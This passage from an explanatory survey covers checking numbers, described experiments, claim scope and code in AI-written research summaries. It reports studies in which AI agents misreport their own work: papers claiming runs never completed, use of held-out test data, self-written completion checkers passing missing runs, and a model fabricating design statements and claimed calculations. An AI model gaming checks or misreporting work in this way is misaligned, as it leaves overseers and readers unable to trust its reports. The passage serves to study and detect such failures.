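- For 13, the checker found the right entry, but its score was just below the threshold, usually because the sentence contained several numbers and many unrelated words.
- For 6, the right entry sat in a dense grid of similar results, so some decoys scored equally well.
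- For 18, a different entry scored higher, most often a log line or an entry with a vague name.

None of these reasons suggests that the number is false, so the software should show a person the sentence and the closest entries rather than delete the number or label it an error. The verdict still helps that person decide what to check first, because 37 percent of the uncertified results in the sample lacked support, compared with 8 percent of the certified ones.

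Alfaqeeh and colleagues then ran the checker on 14,577 numbers in 99 papers from the same benchmark. On average, it certified 76 and 63 percent of the numbers in papers by two OpenAI agents, and between 8 and 17 percent for the other seven agents. It certified about half of the numbers that people had labelled traceable, both for one of the two OpenAI agents and for all the others. The gap therefore probably reflects real differences in how well the reported numbers match the saved results.

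For the agent based on Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 99 percent of the values existed somewhere in the files, but the checker certified only 14 percent. The benchmark's model judge had rated this agent's papers highly. The researchers suggest it examined only a few headline numbers, which were mostly right, but they haven't tested this explanation. If so, spot checks of a summary's most prominent numbers could give a misleading picture of the rest.

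### Using a model as the verifier

Unlike the word score, a language model can recognise that "averages" and "mean" refer to the same thing. However, models often accept a wrong number even when given the correct evidence. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, altered the numbers in true claims about current affairs and other public topics to make the claims false, and supplied the correct evidence. In one example, the unemployment rate was 3.5 percent in the evidence and "six percent" in the altered claim.

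OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro recognised 74 percent of the altered claims as false. That average includes some unusual changes, such as replacing the digits with "#" symbols, which it caught only 17 percent of the time. It did better with ordinary wrong numbers, but when those were chosen at random it still accepted about one in ten. Newer models may do better.

Training helped Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, reach 97.7 percent when the training data mixed original and altered claims. After training on original claims alone, it recognised less than 9 percent of the altered ones. Anyone who trains a verifier should therefore include wrong numbers in the training examples and test the verifier on more of them.

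Alfaqeeh and colleagues compared their checker with Claude Opus 5.5, which they gave the human labellers' guide, the text around each number, and the three best-matching entries. Across all 211 results, the model accepted 95 percent of the traceable numbers, far more than the checker did. But it also accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported numbers, compared with 7 for the checker. All 19 were misattributions, and the model accepted none of the six numbers labelled "not found".

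The two methods make different mistakes, so they work better together. The following breakdown, inferred from the published totals, covers the 129 results not used for tuning.

| Checker | Model | Numbers | Traceable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certifies | Accepts | 52 | 51 |
| Certifies | Rejects | 5 | 0 |
| Doesn't certify | Accepts | 50 | 40 |
| Doesn't certify | Rejects | 22 | 3 |

Numbers that both methods accepted were almost always right. All five numbers that the checker certified and the model rejected were wrong, so a certificate from the checker shouldn't override a rejection by the model. A person who read only the 27 numbers that the model rejected would find 24 of the 35 errors. Reading the 50 that only the model accepted would find another 10. These counts are small and the sample isn't typical, but they suggest reviewing the numbers the model rejected first, then those that only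 the model accepted.

Another way to handle different wording is to replace the checker's count of shared words with a similarity score from a small language model, but this made the checker worse. With no decoy test and a threshold set for similar precision, it certified 21 of the 129 results instead of 57. Names in result files often differ by only a few characters, such as the "std" that marks a standard deviation, and a general measure of similarity may give those characters too little weight.

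### When the sources are published papers

This study's evidence came from machine-written files, where each value has a name or short label. The sources of a compiled summary are mostly papers, whose numbers appear in tables and sentences. To use the same method, a program has to label each number itself. For a table cell, it can combine the row label, column header and caption. For a number in prose, it can use the sentence, or the evidence record if the extraction stage produced one. It should also search only the source that the summary cites, so that a matching value in another paper doesn't count.

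Alfaqeeh and colleagues exclude the agents' prose from the evidence because a written statement doesn't prove that an experiment produced a number. A compiled summary has to report what its sources state, so here a paper's prose does count as evidence. This brings new difficulties, since a method may be called "ours" in one table and by its name in another, and a paper's sentences may quote results from earlier work. The researchers warn that their checker would need adapting to other formats, and its 92 percent precision may not carry over.

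Models also have trouble matching a claim to a table. *When LLMs Read Tables Carelessly* (2026) reports that they confuse columns and sometimes skip a row. *ViTaB-A* (2026) found that, for tables in plain text or images, models identified the correct row about 1.3 to 2 times as often as the correct column. That is a particular concern in the example paper, where B's mean and its score on the third seed are in different columns of the same row. In *SciClaimEval* (2026), which includes tables from scientific papers with some cells altered, OpenAI's o4-mini judged both claims in a pair correctly only 68 to 73 percent of the time. That model is from 2025, and current ones may do better.

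Even a correct verdict doesn't show that a model used the right cells. In *Table-Text Alignment*, Ho, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked models to judge claims about scientific tables and list the cells needed for each judgment. GPT-4o gave the right verdict for 88 of 100 sampled claims, but for 58 of those 88, its list had little overlap with the cells a person had chosen. People don't always choose the same cells either. When a second person marked cells for some of the same claims, the overlap between the two people scored 78 out of 100, compared with 51 for the best model on the same measure.

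Some claims were hard to judge from the table alone because several used vague words such as "substantial" and others depended on abbreviations explained only elsewhere in the paper. A person reviewing such a claim needs to see the surrounding text as well as the table.

A practical safeguard is to make the model name the table cell that supports each number. A program can then display the cell's headings, which would show that 87.0 is the score from the third seed, in the same way that a printed label identifies a linked number.

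### Searching outward from the citation

When a report cites sources, a program checking its numbers can search the cited sources first. *Nomad* (Jia, Kamboj and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that explores a collection of documents and writes reports with citations. To evaluate the reports, a program extracts every number, including whole numbers and years, and converts it to a standard form, so that "$1.5M" becomes 1500000. It then looks for the number in the sources cited in the same sentence, list item or table row. If the number isn't there, the program searches more distant citations and then other text. The score depends on where it finds the number.

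| Where the program finds the number | Score |
|---|---|
| In a source cited in the same sentence, list item or table row | 1.0 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, if the sentence has no citation | 0.8 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, if the sentence has no citation | 0.7 |
| Only in an earlier section of the report, or in the system's research history | 0.5 |
| In a source cited elsewhere in the section, though the sentence cites another | 0.4 |
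| In a source cited elsewhere in the report, though the sentence cites another | 0.2 |
| Nowhere, and the cited source can't be retrieved | 0.1 |
| Nowhere, although the cited source is readable, or there is no citation | 0 |

The scores of 0.4 and 0.2 are useful because they identify numbers that may only need a different citation. The score of 0.5 would be risky in a compiled wiki, because an invented "2.4 hours" could receive it just by appearing in two sections.

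Jia and colleagues compared Nomad with two other report writers, GPT Researcher and OpenAI's o3-deep-research. They tested each system on two subjects, global health and development and research on AI agents, with and without a supplied set of documents. The checking program found support for 76 to 84 percent of the numbers in Nomad's reports, compared with 22 to 33 percent for o3-deep-research and 11 to 21 percent for GPT Researcher. The researchers attribute Nomad's higher share to its short citation keys, which make sources easier to retrieve and mean the model doesn't have to write full web addresses.

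The average scores lead to a different conclusion. Out of 100, o3-deep-research scored 65 to 78, Nomad 60 to 68 and GPT Researcher 34 to 45. The scoring table can't fully explain o3-deep-research's high scores. Even if a third of its numbers scored 1.0 and the rest scored 0.5, its average would be only 67. The two sets of figures probably weight long and short reports differently, so neither alone is enough to rank the systems.

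Another basic weakness of this search is that it looks only for the value. In an example from Jia and colleagues, a report gives 15 percent as revenue growth, but the source gives it as user growth. To catch such errors, they also have a model judge whether each source supports the whole claim. On this measure, Nomad scored between 46 and 68 out of 100 and o3-deep-research between 73 and 82, even though Nomad had the largest share of grounded numbers.

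## Checking described experiments and the strength of conclusions

A summary can have every number right and still describe an experiment that nobody ran. Suppose a summary of the example paper reads, "After tuning both methods on a validation set, the authors found that B averaged 85.5 and A averaged 82.0." Both means are correct and matched to the right methods, so the sentence would pass a number check. But the paper mentions neither tuning nor a validation set (data held back for choosing settings), so readers would think the comparison was more careful than the paper shows.

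*Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) documents a case from its own preparation. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, which was helping the author, presented accurate tables from the result files along with three unsupported statements about the study's design. For example, it gave the wrong purpose for one script and criticized the study based on a structure it had not checked. The author noticed inconsistencies and went back to the source documents. The model then wrote that the tables were real but that it had fabricated the statements.

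Models sometimes claim to have run a program when they have not. *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026) searched stored answers for statements that a computer had run a calculation and returned a result. The search flagged 26 answers. Automated annotators judged ten of them to be fabricated, and two experts who read those ten in full agreed on all ten. The search looked only for certain wordings, so it shows that models make such false claims but can't be used to estimate how often.

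### Agent-written papers that failed an integrity check

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent test of described experiments. It uses 15 research problems, mostly from scientists at US national laboratories. For each problem, an author of an existing paper proposed a follow-up study that nobody had published. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15 problems, producing 135 submissions, each with a paper, its code and its logs.

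The scientists' requirements became two lists of questions, or rubrics. One covered the scientific goals, and the other, the integrity rubric, covered faults that would make a submission untrustworthy whatever it reported, such as numbers that can't be traced to a log, or a plan dated after the runs it was supposed to guide. Claude Opus 5 drafted the rubrics and task descriptions, and the scientists made 112 edits to them. The agents knew all the conditions in advance. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then graded every submission four times, and a submission passed a question if it passed in at least three of the four gradings.

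No submission met all the conditions, and 114 of the 135 failed the integrity check. Many failed for several reasons.

| Integrity failure | Submissions |
|---|---|
| The paper and its code don't match | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the recorded evidence | 85 |
| The paper claims work that nobody completed | 68 |
| The agent used held-out test data during development | 23 |
| A comparison or conclusion is misleading | 21 |
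| The paper misreports the results of a baseline | 15 |
| A result typed into the code appears as a computed one | 2 |

A submission failed if it failed a single question, but this strictness explains little of the result. If the pass mark had been 90 percent of the questions, 31 submissions would have passed instead of 21. The agent mattered much more. GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4, while the other six agents passed on none.

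GPT-6 Astra was both the best agent and the judge, which could have helped its score. Lee and colleagues compared the judge with scientists who criticized papers without knowing which agent had written them. The judge agreed with all 41 of the scientists' judgments about whether a paper met its goal, and with 83 percent of the major weaknesses they named that the rubrics covered. Because this comparison started from faults the scientists had found, it can't show how often the judge reports a fault that isn't there. It also didn't test the integrity questions separately. The judge graded 52 submissions four times each and reached the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5 percent of them.

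Lee and colleagues also read the working records of 64 submissions. In 58 of them, the agent had accepted a weak check of its own work. The following cases are typical.

- **Seeds.** Claude Opus 4.8 recorded that every main method had ten seeds, but one baseline had a single run. That baseline always gives the same result, so more runs would have changed nothing, yet the statement still describes nine runs that never happened.
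- **Schedule.** Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of models at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built its completion checker from the schedule instead of the plan. The checker reported 41 of 41 runs complete, with four planned runs missing.
- **Scale.** GLM-5.3 read that an experiment required 64 filters, ran it with 16 on fewer and smaller images, and noted that all criteria were met.
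- **Method.** Claude Opus 4.8 skipped some expensive runs because it had argued that their results would equal those of other runs. Its summary still marked the full set as passed, although its check had covered only half of the required combinations.

In several of these cases, the agent compared its work with a list it had written itself. A checker for a compiled summary can make the same mistake if it takes its list of experiments from the draft, so the list should come from the sources.

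The training settings reported in a paper can also differ from those in its code. *ReproBridge* (2026), an audit of machine learning papers and their code, describes a paper that reports a learning rate (the size of each training step) of 10⁻⁴. That paper's released scripts and 171 stored configuration files use 10⁻³.

### Reporting one's own work and summarizing other people's

The rate of 114 in 135 doesn't apply to compiled summaries. An agent that writes up its own experiments has to carry them out first, and the evidence for its statements is in code and logs. It also has instructions about what it should have done, so it can easily report a run that it only planned. A summarizer starts from finished papers and only has to match them.

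*Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026) tested a task closer to summarizing. Agents wrote a full paper from an overview of an existing one, and a model judge compared the result with the original. With a longer overview, the average number of hallucinations fell from 8.8 to 5.8 for Claude Sonnet 4 and from 9.8 to 2.3 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The test used only 12 papers, but it suggests that writers fill in experimental details missing from their notes, which is another reason to record an experiment's conditions during extraction.

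Papers describe many experiments that their authors did not run, including earlier studies, rejected designs and proposals for future work. A summary can wrongly report these as the paper's own experiments, for example by turning "Future work should compare A and B on more datasets" into a claim that the paper made this comparison. A summary of several papers can also combine the dataset of one with the method of another, describing a study that appears in neither.

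When the sources include code, the paper and the code may disagree. *ReproBridge* extracts the paper's requirements separately from inspecting the code, so that the code doesn't influence how the auditor reads the paper. It counts contradictions separately from missing code and from details that the paper omits. If the example paper's code trained for 30 epochs instead of the 40 the paper reports, the page should give both numbers and state that they conflict. If the repository held no training code, the page should not call that a contradiction, because there would be nothing to compare.

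A general-purpose reviewing model may miss such conflicts. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that automatically produces research papers, warns that current automated reviewers are not designed to find methods that differ from their implementation. The system's developers instead used human experts and an audit of each paper's files. *Beyond the Text* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that automates part of this work by turning a paper's claims into a guide for searching its repository.

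### From a sentence to a verdict

A long sentence may contain one claim that the source supports and another that it doesn't. Checking therefore works best on single claims.

1. Split the sentence into claims that can each be true or false separately.
2. Restore the missing context. Replace words such as "it" with the name of the method, and add the dataset and other conditions from the surrounding text.
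3. Fetch the passage that the sentence cites, with its table headings and the paragraphs around it.
4. Give each claim one verdict: supported, partly supported, contradicted or unresolved. Require a quotation from the passage for every verdict except unresolved.
5. Combine the verdicts, and keep, rewrite or remove the sentence.

*AppliedScientist* (2026) uses a similar procedure to find made-up facts in model-written reviews of papers. The checker must list every specific claim and look for it in the paper's prose, formulas and table cells. It may mark a claim as wrong only if the paper contradicts it, not just because the checker can't find it. This is sensible because converting the paper may have dropped the table that held the evidence.

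The review checker doesn't penalize claims it can't settle. A compiled summary needs a stricter rule, which is to search again for evidence on each unresolved claim and remove the claim if the search finds nothing. *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026) stores the verdict and the next action separately. Each claim has a packet of evidence, one label for how the evidence relates to the claim, and a route specifying what the author should review.

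The false sentence "B wins across datasets" contains three claims once the context is restored.

| Single claim | Evidence in the example paper | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| B's mean score is higher than A's | Means of 85.5 and 82.0 | Supported |
| The authors compared A and B on more than one dataset | They used one dataset | Contradicted |
| B would score higher than A on other datasets | None | Unresolved |

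The sentence is partly supported. Deleting it would lose a real finding, so it is better to rewrite it as "B averaged 3.5 points more than A on the one dataset tested, with three runs each." A judge that checked only the first claim would have passed the original sentence.

Labelling each claim as numeric or descriptive also helps. *Deep FinResearch Bench* (Haque, Papadimitriou and colleagues, 2026) does this when checking financial reports against the web pages they cite. The number checks can handle many numeric claims, but descriptive ones, such as "the authors tuned both methods", always need a reader or a model.

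### When splitting creates the error

Splitting a sentence into separate claims can remove the words that make it true or false. For example, a simple split of "B scored higher because it trained for 40 epochs" gives "B scored higher" and "B trained for 40 epochs". The example paper supports both claims, but the "because" is false. A also trained for 40 epochs, so the training length can't explain the difference.

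The opposite mistake is to extract a stronger claim than the sentence makes. From "On this dataset, B scored higher than A, and its worst run beat A's best", a model might extract "B's worst run always beats A's best." The checker would then flag a claim that isn't on the page. Restoring context can also introduce errors. If a model replaces "the baseline" with B instead of A, it will check the wrong claim and may reject a correct sentence.

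The remedy is to treat relations as claims. Words such as "because", "only", "every" and "more than" should each have their own claim or stay attached to the claim they limit. After judging the parts, the verifier should reread the original sentence alongside all the passages. This takes another model call, but it would catch the missing "because".

### How reliable the verifiers are

Either an entailment model or a model judge can produce the verdicts. An entailment model is a fairly small model, trained on pairs of texts, that estimates whether a claim follows from a passage, conflicts with it or does neither. A model judge is a general language model that receives the passage, the claim and written instructions. It usually costs more to run, but it can process a longer passage and generate an explanation for its verdict.

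Small models can fail completely on errors unlike those in their training data. *MedFabric* (2026) tested three small models as classifiers on medical answers that a language model had made false by changing a few words. The researchers kept only fabrications that shared most of their wording with the true answer and that a model judge did not reject in favor of the true answer.

| Classifier | F1 with randomly divided data | F1 on fabrications after training on other data |
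|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.71 | 0.33 |
| ELECTRA | 0.87 | 0.33 |
| DeBERTa | 0.94 | 0.91 |

BERT and ELECTRA had an average precision of 0.25 and recall of 0.50 on the fabrications. A classifier that gives every answer the same label would get these scores if half of the answers were false. In effect, the two models were no longer distinguishing true answers from false ones, although ELECTRA had seemed reliable on the ordinary test. The answers were much shorter than a research paper.

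For longer documents, the available figures come mostly from model judges, and they measure different things. In *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, people examined 97 statements that the judge had labelled as major contradictions and confirmed 96 percent of them. Because they examined only labelled statements, this check couldn't find contradictions that the judge had missed.

Judges do worse when the question is vague. The judge used by Lee and colleagues also assessed criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and there its agreement with the scientists fell to 64 percent. Haque and colleagues asked three models to grade the quality of financial reports. When the models compared pairs of reports, GPT-5 agreed with human experts 80 percent of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro 54 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 31 percent. Newer models may do better, but the gap between these three shows the danger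 of picking a judge without testing it.

These results support asking the verifier questions such as "Does this passage state that the authors used more than one dataset?" rather than "Is this summary accurate?" They also support testing the verifier on the collection itself. The owner can change a few true sentences so that they overstate the paper's experiments or conclusions, mix them with unchanged ones, and count how many of each the verifier flags.

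### A checklist for a described experiment

*RECLAIM* (2026) tests whether agents can reproduce the claims of machine learning papers, and its grading scale covers most of what makes an experiment the right one. For full marks, the agent must have run the correct experiment with the correct procedure, data split and scale. If the result depends on chance, the agent must also have fixed the seed or averaged several runs. A single unseeded run that reaches the target scores one point below full marks.

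The same details can guide a check of a summary.

| Question | Answer for the example paper | A sentence that would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Population: what or whom did the authors study? | Methods A and B | "Methods of this type do better than A." |
| Comparison: what did they compare it with, and under what conditions? | A, also trained for 40 epochs | "B outperforms existing methods." |
| Dataset: which data did they use, and which part? | One dataset | "B wins across datasets." |
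| Repetitions: how many runs, and what changed between them? | Three runs per method, with different seeds | "B won in ten runs." |
| Metric: what did they measure, and how did they combine it? | Score, averaged over the runs | "B trains more efficiently." |
| Outcome: how large was the difference, and how certain is it? | 3.5 points, with no significance test | "B is significantly better." |
| Who ran it? | The paper's authors | "An independent group confirmed B's lead." |

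The verifier should fill in the middle column from the source before reading the summary. Otherwise, a fluent sentence about "both datasets" may lead it to search for a second dataset and accept a passing mention of one. If the summary gives a detail where the source column is blank, that detail must be sourced or removed.

Which part of the dataset a score comes from is easy to overlook. *SciIntegrity-Bench* (2026), a test of research agents, treats it as fabrication if an agent uses the test labels to choose its settings without disclosing this. A score obtained that way was actually measured, but it doesn't show how the method performs on unseen data. A summary that reports a "test score" should keep any statement in the paper about how the authors used the test set.

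Who ran the experiment matters most in literature reviews. Authors often copy a rival method's score from an earlier publication into their own table. A summary that says "The authors measured 82.0 for A" would then be wrong, even with the right number and method. An accurate summary would say "The authors quote 82.0 for A from earlier work."

### Summaries that go further than their papers

Summaries often overstate a study's conclusions without inventing any detail, because dropping a qualification or changing a tense can be enough. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often this happens. They tested ten models on 200 abstracts from science and medical journals, and several of those models on 100 full medical articles, producing 4,900 summaries in total. They checked for three changes in how a summary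 stated the results.

| Change | What the paper might state | What the summary might state |
|---|---|---|
| From a stated group to a whole category | "Three of three runs of B beat A." | "B beats A." |
| From past to present tense | "B scored higher than A." | "B scores higher than A." |
| From a finding to advice | "B had the higher mean." | "Researchers should use B." |

They counted a text as generalized if its results contained at least one of these broader forms. For ChatGPT-4o, DeepSeek and Llama 3.3 70B, the share of generalized texts was 26 to 73 percentage points higher among the summaries than among the originals, depending on the model and prompt. Claude models had the smallest differences, from slightly below zero to 20 points. The most common change was from a stated quantity or group to a whole category.

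Asking for accuracy did not help. Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 had a generalized conclusion. Among ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them, 65 had one after a plain request, 75 after a request to work step by step, and 80 after a request to avoid inaccuracies. Across the tests on abstracts, the accuracy prompt nearly doubled the odds of a generalized conclusion. The odds were 76 percent lower when the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's word choices are, was zero rather than 0.7.

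Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models with experts who summarize articles for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a medical news service. The odds of a generalized conclusion were 4.85 times as high in the models' summaries as in the experts', which did not differ significantly from the articles in this respect. However, this comparison included only OpenAI models and DeepSeek, not the Claude models, which had done best on the abstracts.

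These figures are an upper estimate of harmful overreach. A change from "scored" to "scores" counts as a generalization, but many readers would hardly notice it, and Peters and Chin-Yee did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. A simple rule for a compiled summary is to keep the past tense for results, name the group studied, and give advice only if the source does.

The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier. A later study by the same lead author helps explain why these changes matter, though it is not a replication. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) compared how laypeople, scientists and language models interpret general statements such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and found that their interpretations differ. A scientist may therefore accept a sentence as ordinary shorthand when other readers take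 it to cover more people. Papers written by Claude-based agents provide more recent evidence that the tendency persists.

### Recording what a study did not test

ScientistCrew, the writing system by Nguyen and Bagci that recalculates its numbers with recipes, also restricts the claims a paper can make. Before drafting begins, one agent builds a claim ledger that records each permitted claim with its scope, evidence and strength. A comparison counts as strong only if a statistical test gives a p-value below 0.05. The writers may state only claims from the ledger, at the recorded scope, and another agent, the claim auditor, compares the finished sentences with the ledger.

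Nguyen and Bagci first tested the auditor on planted errors. They rewrote six claims in a finished paper to go beyond the evidence, without changing any numbers. For example, they changed a result on one dataset to a result on both, and an insignificant difference to a significant one. The auditor caught all six in each of three runs and flagged only two of the 57 unchanged claims it judged across those runs. A separate auditor caught all five citations that the researchers had switched to the wrong paper.

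Real errors were harder to handle. Two people audited the five finished papers, using packets that hid which system had written each one, and found only one wrong number. Of the 179 sentences that made claims, they accepted 173, labelled five as overreach and disagreed about one. The disputed sentence credited a single part of a method for an improvement, although the experiment had changed several parts at once. On the two tasks that both systems completed, ScientistCrew's papers and the single agent's had the same average of 1.5 errors per paper.

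The original auditor caught three of the five overreaching sentences, and Nguyen and Bagci traced this weakness to the ledger. In the paper that generalized from logistic regression to "linear classifiers", the auditor matched an overreaching sentence to a ledger entry about logistic regression and accepted the wider wording. It flagged the same sentence when it read the finished paper without a ledger. A verifier that compares a summary with evidence records could fail in the same way, because it may overlook a difference in scope when a record closely matches the topic.

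The planted errors were probably too easy. Most contradicted the paper's results or described work that nobody had done, while the surviving errors replaced a method's name with the name of its class. A good test should include planted errors of this kind.

Nguyen and Bagci then added the study's limits to the ledger. For each limit, they listed a phrase that a writer might use and what the study tested instead. An entry for the example paper could look like this.

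| Part of the ledger entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | B's mean score was higher than A's |
| Scope | One dataset, 40 epochs, three runs per method |
| Evidence | The records for 85.5 and 82.0 |
| Strength | Not strong, because the paper reports no significance test |
| Limit: "across datasets" | Tested on one dataset |
| Limit: "existing methods" | Compared only with A |

A program rejects any sentence that contains a limit phrase unless the sentence cites other work, presents the phrase as a limit, or names what the study tested. "B wins across datasets" would fail, while "The paper does not show whether B wins across datasets" would pass. Claims with words such as "every" or "consistently" need counts of both the settings they cover and the settings where they hold. This rule addresses another error from the audit, in which a paper stated that a measure "does not improve" although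 one row of its own table showed an improvement.

| Check | Overreaching sentences caught, of 5 | Accepted sentences flagged, of 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Original auditor | 3 | 24 |
| Auditor with recorded limits | 4 | 21 |
| Program that only searches for limit phrases | 2 | 12 |

The improvement amounts to one sentence. Nguyen and Bagci wrote the new rules after seeing the human labels, so the rules may fit these five papers better than others. A person who read all 25 sentences flagged by the new auditor would find four real overreaches, which is tolerable for one paper but tiring for a wiki with hundreds of pages. Once the limits exist, the program's phrase search needs no model, so it takes little compute and works as a first pass.

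For a compiled summary, the best time to record a paper's limits is during extraction, when the model has the paper's methods and limitations in its context. If a page covers several papers, its ledger should record each paper's scope separately. The claim "B consistently beats A" would then need a list of every relevant study in the collection and its outcome. If A beat B in one of five studies, "B beat A in four of the five studies" would be safer.

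Sometimes a paper's own conclusion is broader than its evidence supports. Of the 200 original abstracts in the study by Peters and Chin-Yee, 108 contained a generalized conclusion. A summary may report such a conclusion faithfully, but it should attribute it and place the tested scope beside it: "The authors conclude that B is the better method; they tested it on one dataset." If the wiki stated the conclusion in its own voice, readers would not see whose conclusion it was or how narrowly it had been tested.

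A list of limits can't include every phrase a writer might use. If it contains "across datasets", a writer can still claim that B wins "in practice" or "in general", and a program that matches phrases won't catch it. A person should therefore check the sentences that state a page's main conclusions against the ledger entry, even when those sentences pass the program's check.

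## Checking code and commands

Research summaries often include code, such as a function from a paper's repository or a command for repeating an experiment, and readers tend to assume that the authors ran it. The example repository holds one file, `clip.py`, with two lines:

```python
def clip_scores(x, limit=5):
    return [max(-limit, min(limit, v)) for v in x]
```

The function clips a method's raw outputs, which are not the scores in the results table, to between −5 and 5 during training. The paper mentions this clipping, but the limit of 5 appears only in the code. A model that retypes the function for a summary could mistakenly write `limit=10`.

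| Check | Result for the retyped function |
|---|---|
| Does the code parse? | Yes |
| Do all names exist? | Yes |
| Does it run on [1, 2, 3]? | Yes, and it returns the same list as the original |
| Does it run on [3, 7, 12]? | Yes, and it returns [3, 7, 10] |
| Do the lines match the repository? | No, the repository has `limit=5` |

The original code returns [3, 5, 5] for the list in the fourth row. The changed version returns [3, 7, 10], which a reader can recognize as wrong only by comparing it with the original.

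### Labels for code

Code can reach a summary page in three ways, and a reader should trust it to a different degree in each case.

| Label | Where the code came from | What the reader can conclude | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied | A program took the lines from the repository | The authors published exactly this | Fingerprint |
| Adapted | Someone changed lines from the repository | The authors published something similar | List of changes |
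| Illustrative | The model wrote it to explain a method | The authors may have done it differently | Names, a test run and the paper's equations |

Without a label, a reader can't tell whether `limit=10` is the paper's setting, a deliberate change or a mistake. The label should be a comment on the first line of the code block, because people often copy code without the text around it. A program should assign the "copied" label, and only after the fingerprints match. Code with no recorded origin should count as illustrative.

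### Inserting copied code by program

The safest way to copy code is to keep the model from typing it.

1. Freeze the repository and store its address and the full identifier of the commit.
2. Have the model name a file path and a range of lines.
3. Have a program read those lines from the frozen copy and insert them into the page.
4. Store a fingerprint of the inserted lines with their repository, commit, path and range.
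5. Before each publication, compute the fingerprint of the block on the page and compare it with the stored one.

For the example function, the third step could use this command, where `4e7a91c` stands for the commit:

```
git show 4e7a91c:clip.py | sed -n '1,2p'
```

Changing the 5 to 10 changes the fingerprint, so the program would not publish the block as copied code. This check should count differences in spacing, unlike the exact quotation check for prose, because indentation can change what a Python program does.

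A link to the repository's main page is a poor substitute for these steps. *Do Papers Tell the Whole Story?* (2026) found that the code links in five of 49 bioinformatics papers no longer worked. *PARNESS* (2026) describes an automated research system that copies each repository and identifies parts such as the training script and the configuration, which helps it find relevant code. A quoted block of code also needs the commit and line range.

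Matching fingerprints show that the lines are genuine, but the experiment may have run them with different settings. If a training script called `clip_scores(x, limit=3)`, the experiment would have used 3, even though an exact copy of the function shows a default of 5. The program should therefore search the repository for calls to the function and for configuration files that override its defaults.

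### Showing the changes in adapted code

Sometimes a change is useful, for example to shorten a function or update it for a newer library. The page should then show the differences from the original, and a program should produce that list from the frozen copy. A model's own account of its edits could omit the one that matters. For the retyped function, the list has two lines:

```diff
-def clip_scores(x, limit=5):
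+def clip_scores(x, limit=10):
```

Each change needs a reason, and this one has none, so the 5 should be restored. If most of the lines have changed, it is more honest to call the code illustrative.

A changed default is an error in a summary that presents the function as the authors' own, because anyone who calls `clip_scores(x)` without passing `limit=5` will get the wrong limit. *SciCoQA* (Baumgärtner and Gurevych, 2026), which tests whether models can find conflicts between papers and their code, leaves out different defaults if the code still supports the paper's settings, because users can choose those settings themselves. That rule makes sense when the question is whether a repository can reproduce a paper, but it is too lenient for this kind of summary.

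### Checking illustrative code

Illustrative code has no original to compare it with, so it needs several weaker checks.

1. Parse the code into a syntax tree, a structured list of its imports, calls and arguments. Reject it if it doesn't parse.
2. Resolve every import. Use the packages and versions that the source repository lists, and have a person approve any others before installing them.
3. Compare every function call with the function's signature (its name and permitted arguments) in that fixed version of the library.
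4. Run the code in an isolated environment with no network access, passwords or private files, and with a time limit.
5. Compare each operation, constant and default with the paper's equations and settings. Mark any that have no source.

The last step should include test inputs worked out from the equation before anyone looks at the code. Suppose the model illustrates the clipping with `min(limit, v)` alone. With a limit of 5, this gives the right answer for [3, 7, 12], but it returns −8 instead of −5 for an input of −8, so a test with only positive numbers would miss the error.

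Commands need similar checks. A summary might include an ordinary-looking command that uses the paper's real number of epochs, such as `python train.py --epochs 40`, even though the example repository has no `train.py`. A program can check that the file exists at the stored commit and that the script accepts the `--epochs` option.

### How often models invent packages

A package is a bundle of code that a programmer installs by name from a public registry. In *We Have a Package for You!*, a large early study of invented packages, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code. Of the 2.23 million packages the models recommended, 19.7 percent did not exist. The average rate was 5.2 percent for commercial models and 21.7 percent for open ones.

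Asking the same model again is a poor check because it often repeats the same invented package name. When the researchers repeated 500 prompts that had produced an invented package, the same name came back in all ten reruns for 43 percent of the prompts and in none for 39 percent.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave the same sets of prompts to five newer models in April 2026. Between 3.6 percent (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 5.0 percent (GPT-5.4-mini) of their package mentions were invented. The rate for DeepSeek V3.2, an open model, was 4.8 percent. These rates are about the same as those of the commercial models in the earlier study, but the comparison is rough because Spracklen and colleagues also asked the models to list the packages their code needed, while Churilov counted only names in install commands and import statements. The test did not include the strongest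 models of late 2026.

Small models still do much worse. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses Against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports an average package hallucination rate of 24.7 percent for Python across eight models, including some with under two billion parameters. Adding a retrieval step reduced the rate to 11.5 percent.

A checker can also mistake real packages and modules for invented ones. Python code uses `import yaml`, for example, but the package to install is called PyYAML. Churilov's earlier versions counted such import names as missing packages, and correcting this and other mistakes lowered every model's rate by about a fifth. Modules that come with Python cause a similar problem. Counting them as inventions would have raised the 24.7 percent above to 32.3 percent.

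A name in the registry is not necessarily safe, because anyone can register an invented name and attach harmful code to it. Of the 2,282 invented names in Churilov's study, 25 had been registered within about six months, at least one of them with malware. The models also suggested at least 23 names that had previously hosted malware. The second step above therefore relies on the repository's own list and a person's approval.

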